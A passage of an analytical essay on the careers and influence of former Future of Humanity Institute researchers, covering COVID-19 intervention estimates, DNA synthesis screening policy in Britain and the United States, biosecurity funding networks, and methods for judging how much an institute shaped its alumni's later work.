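Here R₀ is the value without any measures, and e₁ and e₂ are the effects of the first and second measures. The model estimated the effects that best fitted the daily cases and deaths in all the countries together, allowing for the delay after infection.

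| Measure | Estimated cut in R | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Limit gatherings to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Limit gatherings to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Limit gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Close some high-risk businesses, such as bars | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Close most non-essential businesses that serve people in person | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Close schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
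| Add a stay-at-home order to the other measures | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The average country began with an R of about 3.3. With the strictest limit on gatherings, most non-essential businesses shut, and schools and universities closed, R would have fallen to 3.3 × 0.58 × 0.73 × 0.62, or about 0.87. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1, so on these estimates many countries could have controlled the first wave without ordering people to stay at home.

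The ranges are wide because governments often introduced several measures within days of each other. Most countries closed schools and universities at almost the same time, so the model can't reliably separate their effects. It also can't separate the direct effect of a closure from the effect of frightening people into being careful. The estimates are specific to early 2020. When some of the same researchers studied Europe's second wave, they found smaller effects, probably because people and institutions had already become more careful.

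Sandberg says the paper became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of *Science*. He is probably counting mentions in the news and online, because older papers in the journal have far more academic citations. This attention doesn't prove that governments changed their policies because of the paper.

Kulveit's forecasting project dealt with governments more directly. Its website reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg, and the project prepared analyses for officials in several countries. The plan for a worldwide version ended because Oxford had difficulty accepting the grant. By then rich countries had other forecasters, so the loss was probably greater for countries with few of their own, though forecasts would have helped them only if their governments had acted on them.

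### Where the members went

| Person | Tie to FHI | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Cassidy Nelson | Research scholar, then co-lead of the biosecurity team | Head of biosecurity policy at CLTR (2024) |
| Piers Millett | Senior research fellow | Executive director of IBBIS (undated profile) |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Director of research | Led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (October 2025) |
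| Gregory Lewis | Co-lead of the biosecurity team | Unclear |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Doctoral student affiliated with FHI | Unclear |

Before FHI, Nelson had worked in public health in Australia and advised the World Health Organization and an American commission on biodefence, according to CLTR. She was still finishing her doctorate, on detecting new pathogens, when CLTR appointed her, and had completed it by the time CLTR published her biography, *Cassidy Nelson*, in 2024. Her colleague Sophie Rose has studied genetic attribution and the governance of DNA synthesis at CLTR, according to FAS's *Sophie Rose*. CLTR has therefore employed one of the FHI team's leaders and continued work on one of its main subjects.

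Millett's move was less of a change than it looks, because he already worked at iGEM and a company called Biosecure while he was at FHI. SB7's *Piers Millett*, a biography from that period, also describes him as a consultant to the World Health Organization. His career in international biosecurity would very likely have continued without FHI, though the institute gave him time to write about extreme risks.

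Lewis has kept publishing in the field. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Williams, Lewis and colleagues, including Rose of CLTR, point out that there is little data on how often laboratory accidents and misuse happen, a gap that Lewis and Manheim's list had begun to fill.

Sandbrink is best known for a 2023 paper on two ways AI might increase biological risk. Chatbots could give more people access to existing knowledge, while specialised design tools could increase the harm experts can cause. The distinction is useful to governments because each risk needs different safeguards. No firm public evidence shows that he or Lewis has held a post in the British government, so neither should be counted among the FHI people who joined it.

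### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares screening these orders to a security check. The supplier checks each order against databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and fills, delays or refuses the order. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and making it is the kind of difficult step that Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests protecting.

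Leading suppliers formed a consortium to do screening in 2009, and the American government published voluntary guidance the following year. But screening means paying for software and staff, so suppliers that don't screen can charge less. In *Future Proof*, the FHI team later proposed making screening compulsory in Britain.

IBBIS tries to lower the cost of screening by offering suppliers free, open-source software called the Common Mechanism. The software began at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Washington nonprofit that set up IBBIS. It flags orders that resemble genes of concern and is designed to clear harmless lookalikes, so that staff have fewer cases to check by hand. IBBIS also promotes common standards for checking customers. It can't make anyone use its tools, but a government can more easily require screening when a free tool exists.

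In mid-2026, Britain still relied on its voluntary guidance from 2024, but ministers were considering a law. *Future Proof* had made this its main recommendation on DNA five years earlier. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that one option was to amend existing legislation to make companies verify that their customers were legitimate and report suspicious orders.

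American policy went further, but less directly. A framework that the Biden administration issued in 2024 required companies selling DNA to federally funded researchers to take six steps from 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and suppliers had little idea what to expect in the meantime. In October 2026, Ram warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that suppliers would soon have to identify sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble, and that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

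The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. Its main requirements, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, are these:

- Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
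- New benchtop machines must refuse a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and may be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Until then, the two countries' rules compare as follows:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Guidance, 2024 | National policy, November 2026 |
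| Compulsory screening? | No | Only for sales to federally funded scientists, in stages |
| Next step | Possible legislation | Bills in Congress to cover other customers |

The biggest gap in the American policy is privately funded work. A company that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives the views of several American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-author of the FHI team's attribution paper, welcomed the policy but worried that customers could spread their purchases among suppliers. Gronvall, who had written about information hazards with the team, said that older benchtop machines are not covered and that screening is only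 one tool. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

Two bills in Congress could close part of the gap. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would direct the Department of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo. But ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, so a determined buyer might look abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them.

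The FHI team probably deserves little of the credit for the American rules. Hopkins attributes the rules' momentum to security concerns in both parties, support from industry and biosecurity incidents. Fear of AI also contributed. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. The team's former members argued for the policy before it was popular, and Millett's organisation has made it cheaper to follow, but none of these former members is known to have drafted the American rules.

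### When alumni give out the money

Snyder-Beattie may have more influence over biosecurity than any of his former colleagues, because a grantmaker can decide whether to fund a new organisation, while a researcher at a think tank has to persuade officials to act. His influence is harder to see, since the public rarely hears about rejected applications.

His priorities extend well beyond DNA. In an October 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he argued for protective masks, cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and faster medical responses. Most of these would help against any pandemic, including one that starts in an unmonitored laboratory.

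Money and people have moved between FHI, Open Philanthropy and the biosecurity groups. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FHI $115,652 towards hiring Millett. Jaime Yassif, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme at the time, recommended about $40 million in grants, according to her NTI biography. She then joined NTI, which later set up IBBIS under Millett. Snyder-Beattie left FHI for Open Philanthropy, where Nick Beckstead, another former FHI researcher, had handled the institute's largest grant.

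Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, lists more than $29 million in grants from Coefficient Giving to what appears to be NTI's biosecurity programme. The total is unverified, and some of the grants may date from before Snyder-Beattie's time. If the figure is roughly right, Coefficient Giving, which used to fund FHI, paid for much of the work at NTI, which created Millett's present employer, IBBIS. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has funded IBBIS directly.

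Such grants have a reasonable defence. Few people work on the worst biological risks, and a funder who refused to support anyone he knew would have to turn away many of the best-qualified applicants. He may also know from experience whose work is careless. But he may share his former colleagues' blind spots, and they may hesitate to criticise the person who pays them. Declaring conflicts and leaving some decisions to other staff can reduce favouritism, but neither does much to correct assumptions that the whole office shares.

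A second funder helps only if it is reasonably independent. Sentinel Bio, another biosecurity funder, employs Joshua Monrad, who co-wrote Brauner's COVID-19 study. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and two colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still sell without full screening, so the plan also depends on attackers not knowing which ones. The targets are clear enough for outsiders to check, so it matters less who set them.

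CLTR, IBBIS, NTI and Sentinel Bio all support screening, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their staff have worked together and some of the organizations probably share funders. Major American DNA companies' support for a law covering the whole market is more persuasive, since they would have to pay for the checks. But they also have something to gain, because the law would impose those costs on cheaper rivals that don't screen.

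## What the cases share, and how much the institute can be credited with

Several of the people who went from FHI to the most powerful posts had short or indirect ties to the institute. The table compares twelve people, in order of how long they were at FHI. A route counts as direct if there is no record of another employer between FHI and the later post.

| Person | Time at FHI | Most senior post since | Route to it | Are FHI's ideas visible in the later work? |
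|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | At least 10 years | Senior researcher at AIGI | Direct | Yes, on AI risk |
| Jan Kulveit | 5 years | Head of a research group in Prague | Direct | Yes, on how people might lose control of their future |
| Ben Garfinkel | About 4 years | Executive director of GovAI | Direct, with his team | Yes, in most of GovAI's research |
| Allan Dafoe | About 4 years | Senior director at Google DeepMind | Direct | Partly, in tests for extreme risks |
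| Jade Leung | Up to 4 years | The prime minister's AI adviser, until September 2026 | Through OpenAI | Partly, and more in *Future Proof* than at AISI |
| Cassidy Nelson | At least 2 years | Head of biosecurity policy at CLTR | Direct | Yes, on engineered diseases |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | At least 2 years | Head of biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy | Direct | Yes, on engineered diseases |
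| Miles Brundage | About 2 years | Senior adviser at OpenAI; now runs AVERI | Direct to OpenAI | Partly, in outside testing of models |
| Carina Prunkl | About 2 years | A lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* | Through another Oxford institute | Unclear, because the report has many contributors |
| Ashwin Acharya | About 2 years | Policy researcher at several think tanks | Direct | Partly, on AI that escapes control |
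| Jason Matheny | About 1 year, as an associate | President of RAND | Through the US government and CSET | Yes, but he held them before he came |
| Jan Leike | About 6 months, then an associate | Joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team; now at Anthropic | Through DeepMind | Hardly |

How long these people spent at FHI predicts what they worked on afterwards better than it predicts how high they rose. Ord, Kulveit and Garfinkel each spent about four years or more there, and all three still work on questions FHI was working on before they left. Matheny and Leike, who spent a year or less there, rose at least as high. Dafoe is the main exception, since he had a long tie to FHI and went straight to a senior job at DeepMind.

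Time explains part of this. Someone who left in 2010 has had many more years to be promoted than someone who left in 2023, and more employers who can claim some credit. The twelve are also among the best-known people with ties to FHI, so they are a poor guide to everyone else.

Distinctive ideas are the easiest to trace to FHI. Ough cites a list by Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, of concepts that FHI's staff at least partly developed, including information hazards and the "unilateralist's curse". The curse arises when any member of a group can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous result. The member who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, so the group acts too often even if everyone means well. When a policy paper uses a term like this, FHI probably influenced it, directly or indirectly. Ideas such as outside testing or a government chief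 risk officer are weaker evidence of FHI's influence, because other people had them too.

### Training, selection or a growing field

FHI may have taught its people skills and ways of thinking that they would not have learned elsewhere. It may instead have picked people who would have succeeded anyway. Or the field may have grown so fast that almost anyone who joined early would look influential by now.

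FHI's members gave selection a lot of weight. One told Sandberg that copying FHI's structure would achieve little, because the institute depended on "having the right (rare) people and a particular intellectual culture". The same person thought that protecting researchers from outside demands could help once such people were there. If that is right, the credit can't be divided cleanly between selection and training, because talented researchers might have achieved little without the freedom FHI offered, and that freedom might not have helped other people.

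The pattern in the table is weak evidence that FHI's training had an effect, because the people who stayed longer would probably have continued its work more faithfully even if it had taught them nothing. FHI offered longer stays to the people it thought suited it best, and Sandberg adds that short contracts tended to keep those who loved the work and put off careerists.

The growth of the field is hard to dismiss as an explanation for the success of FHI's former researchers. When companies and governments began to hire for AI governance, very few people had several years' experience of it, so those few could rise quickly whether or not they were exceptional. A similar problem arises in evaluating the early-career fellowships given by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to the Careers Research & Advisory Centre's *Royal Society Early-career Research Fellowships*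 (2025), 45% of recent University Research Fellows became professors or better straight after their award, up from 34% in the previous survey. The number of professors in British universities had also risen, so the fellowships may not have become any more effective.

FHI deserves some credit for helping the field grow, mainly through *Superintelligence*. But most of the jobs came after ChatGPT and the enormous commercial investment in AI, neither of which depended on FHI.

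### How other programmes track their alumni

The Royal Society has surveyed its former fellows twice since 2017. The second survey showed people their earlier answers, so they only had to correct what had changed. By early 2024, 1,142 of the 1,370 people invited (83%) had replied at least once. The researchers had no working contact details for about 300 others, mostly from the early years. Counting them lowers the response rate to roughly 70%, which is still very good.

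Of the University Research Fellows who replied to the second survey and were still working, 94% were at universities or public research institutes. The Careers Research & Advisory Centre believes the true share is lower, because people who leave academia are harder to find. A survey of FHI's alumni would also have more trouble finding people who had left the field.

Even if every fellow had replied, the survey would not show what the fellowships caused. Of the recent fellows who replied, 95% thought the award had made it easier to get a permanent job. They may be right, but the Royal Society aimed to choose the most promising young scientists, many of whom would have found permanent jobs anyway. In a commentary on the first survey, the Royal Society acknowledged that the survey had no control group and recorded only the fellows' own views.

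Commonwealth scholarships pay for people from other Commonwealth countries to take British degrees. The evaluation in the Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *CSC Contribution Analysis Report* (2024) has a control group of sorts, made up of comparable people who did not get a scholarship but were asked the same questions. At the start, 919 of them answered. Two years after the study period 147 did, and after four years only 22 did, compared with 1,372 scholars at the same stage. The Commission has to ask the non-scholars for consent every time, and they have little reason to keep replying. With 22 people, a single answer changes the result by more than four percentage points.

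After two years, the scholars were somewhat more likely than the others to report an effect on policy, but the association was weak. Being a scholar was also weakly associated with reporting international impact, and there was no clear difference in impact within people's own institutions or local areas. People reported their own impact, and the panels that chose the scholars may have noticed strengths that the comparison doesn't account for.

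The Commission's latest evaluation, *Skills, Networks, and Development Impact* (Harrison, Anwar and colleagues, 2026), draws stronger conclusions without solving these problems. It finds that scholars are more likely than non-scholars to take on leadership roles and to start new organisations or departments. But it still relies on self-reports and lacks a comparison group for the later years. That gap matters for FHI too, because its claim is about lasting influence.

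In both programmes, the results depend heavily on when the survey is done. *Successes and complexities* (Mawer, Quraishi and Day, 2016) reports an earlier survey of Commonwealth scholars and fellows, in which 5% lived outside their home region one or two years after their awards, compared with 25% of those who had finished three or four years before. Involvement in policy also takes time. Only 6% of the Royal Society's most recent University Research Fellows contributed to national policy more than once a year, compared with 24% of those who had finished before 1998. FHI's list of first jobs from 2020 was therefore bound to miss much of what its researchers did later.

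### What would settle the question for FHI

FHI could have asked its new recruits what they would have done if they had not got the job. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission asks scholars a similar question before they begin, and about two thirds say they could not have taken the same qualification in Britain without the scholarship. People who have just won an award may exaggerate how much they needed it, but they don't yet know how their careers will turn out. There is no sign that FHI kept such answers, and asking its alumni now would be much less reliable.

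A better method is to compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. Thijs Bol and his colleagues did this with early-career research grants in the Netherlands, according to The Scientist's *Study*. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff should be about equally good, so a large later gap between them probably comes from the grant. The winners later got more funding, partly because people who had lost applied less often for later grants.

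FHI's Research Scholars Programme would suit this method. If the selectors' rankings survive, someone could compare the ten scholars from the second round with the next ten on the list. The two groups should have been similar and would have entered the field at the same time, so the comparison would account for both selection and the field's growth.

But the groups are so small that a difference between them could be due to chance. As an invented example, suppose that 7 of the 10 scholars and 4 of the 10 runners-up now held senior posts. If FHI had made no difference and the eleven posts had gone to the twenty people at random, the scholars would still have got seven or more about 18% of the time. Combining several rounds would help a little.

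Even a clear gap would not prove that FHI had taught anyone anything, because employers may have trusted the name on the CV. FHI would still have affected people's careers, but that effect would have less to do with the quality of its research culture.

Where a comparison is impossible, the Commission uses "contribution analysis". Its evaluators write down each step by which a programme is supposed to produce a result, look for evidence of each, and then consider what else could explain the result. For Brundage's work on red teaming, there is fairly good evidence for each step from the malicious-use report to OpenAI's practice, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have done the same without him. The method can support a reasoned case for his influence but can't prove it. The Commission has more evidence than there is for FHI, and in 2022 the British Treasury put the Commission's evidence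 at level 2 on a five-level scale, accepting that scholarship programmes would struggle to reach level 3.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 alumni hold senior posts in the field, and that each of them had a 60% chance of entering it without FHI. About 12 would then have entered anyway, and FHI accounts for the other 8. If the chance was 90%, about 18 would have entered anyway and FHI accounts for only 2. In general, with *N* alumni and a chance *p* of entering without FHI, the number it accounts for is

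*N* × (1 − *p*).

Two people could look at the same list of 20 names and disagree by a factor of four about FHI's contribution. The list would not help them settle the disagreement, because it contains no information about *p*.

The chance must also have varied greatly between people. It was probably close to 100% for Matheny, who had published on human extinction before he became an associate. It was presumably lower for the research scholar who said that FHI's support had let them move into a new field. An average across staff, associates and interns would hide most of this variation, which is one reason to consider each group separately.

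Someone can still enter a field without influencing it. Suppose FHI accounts for 8 of the 20. Most senior posts have several good applicants, so someone else would have filled them. If there was a 75% chance in each case that the other person would have made the same decisions, we would expect FHI to have changed what happened in only 2 of the 8 posts.

The calculation can also understate FHI's influence. Someone who would have entered the field anyway may have picked up a different view of it at FHI, or started several years earlier. An early start could matter a lot when hardly anyone was working on the subject. FHI's books and papers also influenced people who never worked there, whom a count of alumni leaves out. Any of this influence could have been good or bad.

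### What the alumni say

Former members do describe a real effect and a plausible way it came about. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom's researchers did not have to teach and faced less pressure over time to publish in the usual places, so they could work on AI governance or engineered diseases before these subjects had journals or many employers. Sandberg likewise thinks FHI's main strength was writing about topics before they became fashionable.

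Cotton-Barratt's praise is particularly credible because he had resigned over how Bostrom ran the institute. He told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had still done a great job of building it and that "the world has lost somewhere special". Lewis Hammond, who was there at the end, is also mostly grateful for his time there.

This testimony is incomplete and biased. Ough names no former researcher whom FHI chose to let go, although Sandberg estimates that FHI did not offer most of its hires an extension. Sandberg calls his own report an epitaph, and many of the people who spoke believed that Oxford had treated them badly, which gives them a reason to stress how much the university destroyed.

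Even completely honest people can't observe how their lives would have gone otherwise. One former Commonwealth scholar, a Nigerian agricultural scientist, called his scholarship the foundation for "virtually 80% of what I do today". The scholarship was clearly important to him, but neither he nor anyone else can check that figure. Statements by FHI's alumni are good evidence of what the institute was like and what they valued in it, but much weaker evidence of where they would be without it.

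### One network in every role

If the alumni are as influential as FHI's admirers believe, their influence is also a reason for concern. Critics in London and Washington have complained about individual appointments. The broader criticism is that a single network, with much of its money from one philanthropic funder, now advises governments on AI, helps write and apply the rules, pays for the research and supplies staff to the companies. The claim about rules fits Anderljung's work on the European code of practice better than it fits AISI, which can't block a model's release.

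People in these roles are supposed to check one another. A government tester should be suspicious of what a company says about its own model, and a funder should notice when research is weak. People who trained together can still do this honestly. The greater danger is that they will all overlook the same thing and take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much agreement is worth. Suppose that *n* groups each estimate some risk, equally reliably, and that the correlation between any two groups' errors is *r*. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of

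*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent estimates. With five groups and a correlation of 0.5, which is again an invented number, this comes to about 1.7. A minister who heard the same advice from all five would have fewer than two independent opinions.

The usual reply is that the alumni compete and disagree. Anthropic, where Leike works, and Google DeepMind, where Dafoe works, do compete for the same customers and researchers. Alumni have also disagreed publicly several times.

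- **How AI might take over.** In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one AI system would improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, has argued against this for years. He expects progress to be spread across many systems and organisations. Drexler's case for a collection of narrower AI services, which he made at FHI, is closer to Hanson's view than to Bostrom's.
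- **How fast AI will improve.** Ord thinks progress may soon slow, while Aschenbrenner, the former intern, expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027.
- **China.** The warning by Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot against an AI arms race pulls policy in a different direction from the export controls that Matheny said RAND had informed, though someone could consistently support both.
- **Who should check the companies.** Brundage wants outside audits of every leading developer, while the framework that Dafoe helped to introduce at Google DeepMind mostly lets the company decide when to involve outsiders. Researchers at GovAI, which Dafoe founded, have also criticised the kind of allowance the framework makes for competitors' releases.

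Hanson's dispute with Bostrom is the most direct of these disagreements. In most of the others, people hold conflicting positions without naming each other. Alumni have been blunter about FHI's management than about one another's views on AI.

These disagreements are good evidence that the alumni don't follow a common line, but weaker evidence that they don't share blind spots. Nearly everyone in the table accepts that new technology could cause a global catastrophe and that preventing one deserves a large share of attention. Hanson comes closest to rejecting that view of AI, and he was never on FHI's staff. Although these people disagree about timing and audits, few of them would side with a critic who thinks governments should worry more about biased software or lost jobs.

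Competition between their employers doesn't help much either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted broadly similar safety policies, built around thresholds for dangerous abilities. That may be because thresholds are a sensible idea, or because the people who wrote the policies had read the same papers and knew one another.

It is doubtful how much of this FHI caused. Open Philanthropy funded FHI, GovAI, CSET and the first Horizon fellows, and many of the people involved also belonged to the effective altruism movement. Someone who passed through two or three of these organisations could easily have picked up the same assumptions without working at FHI.
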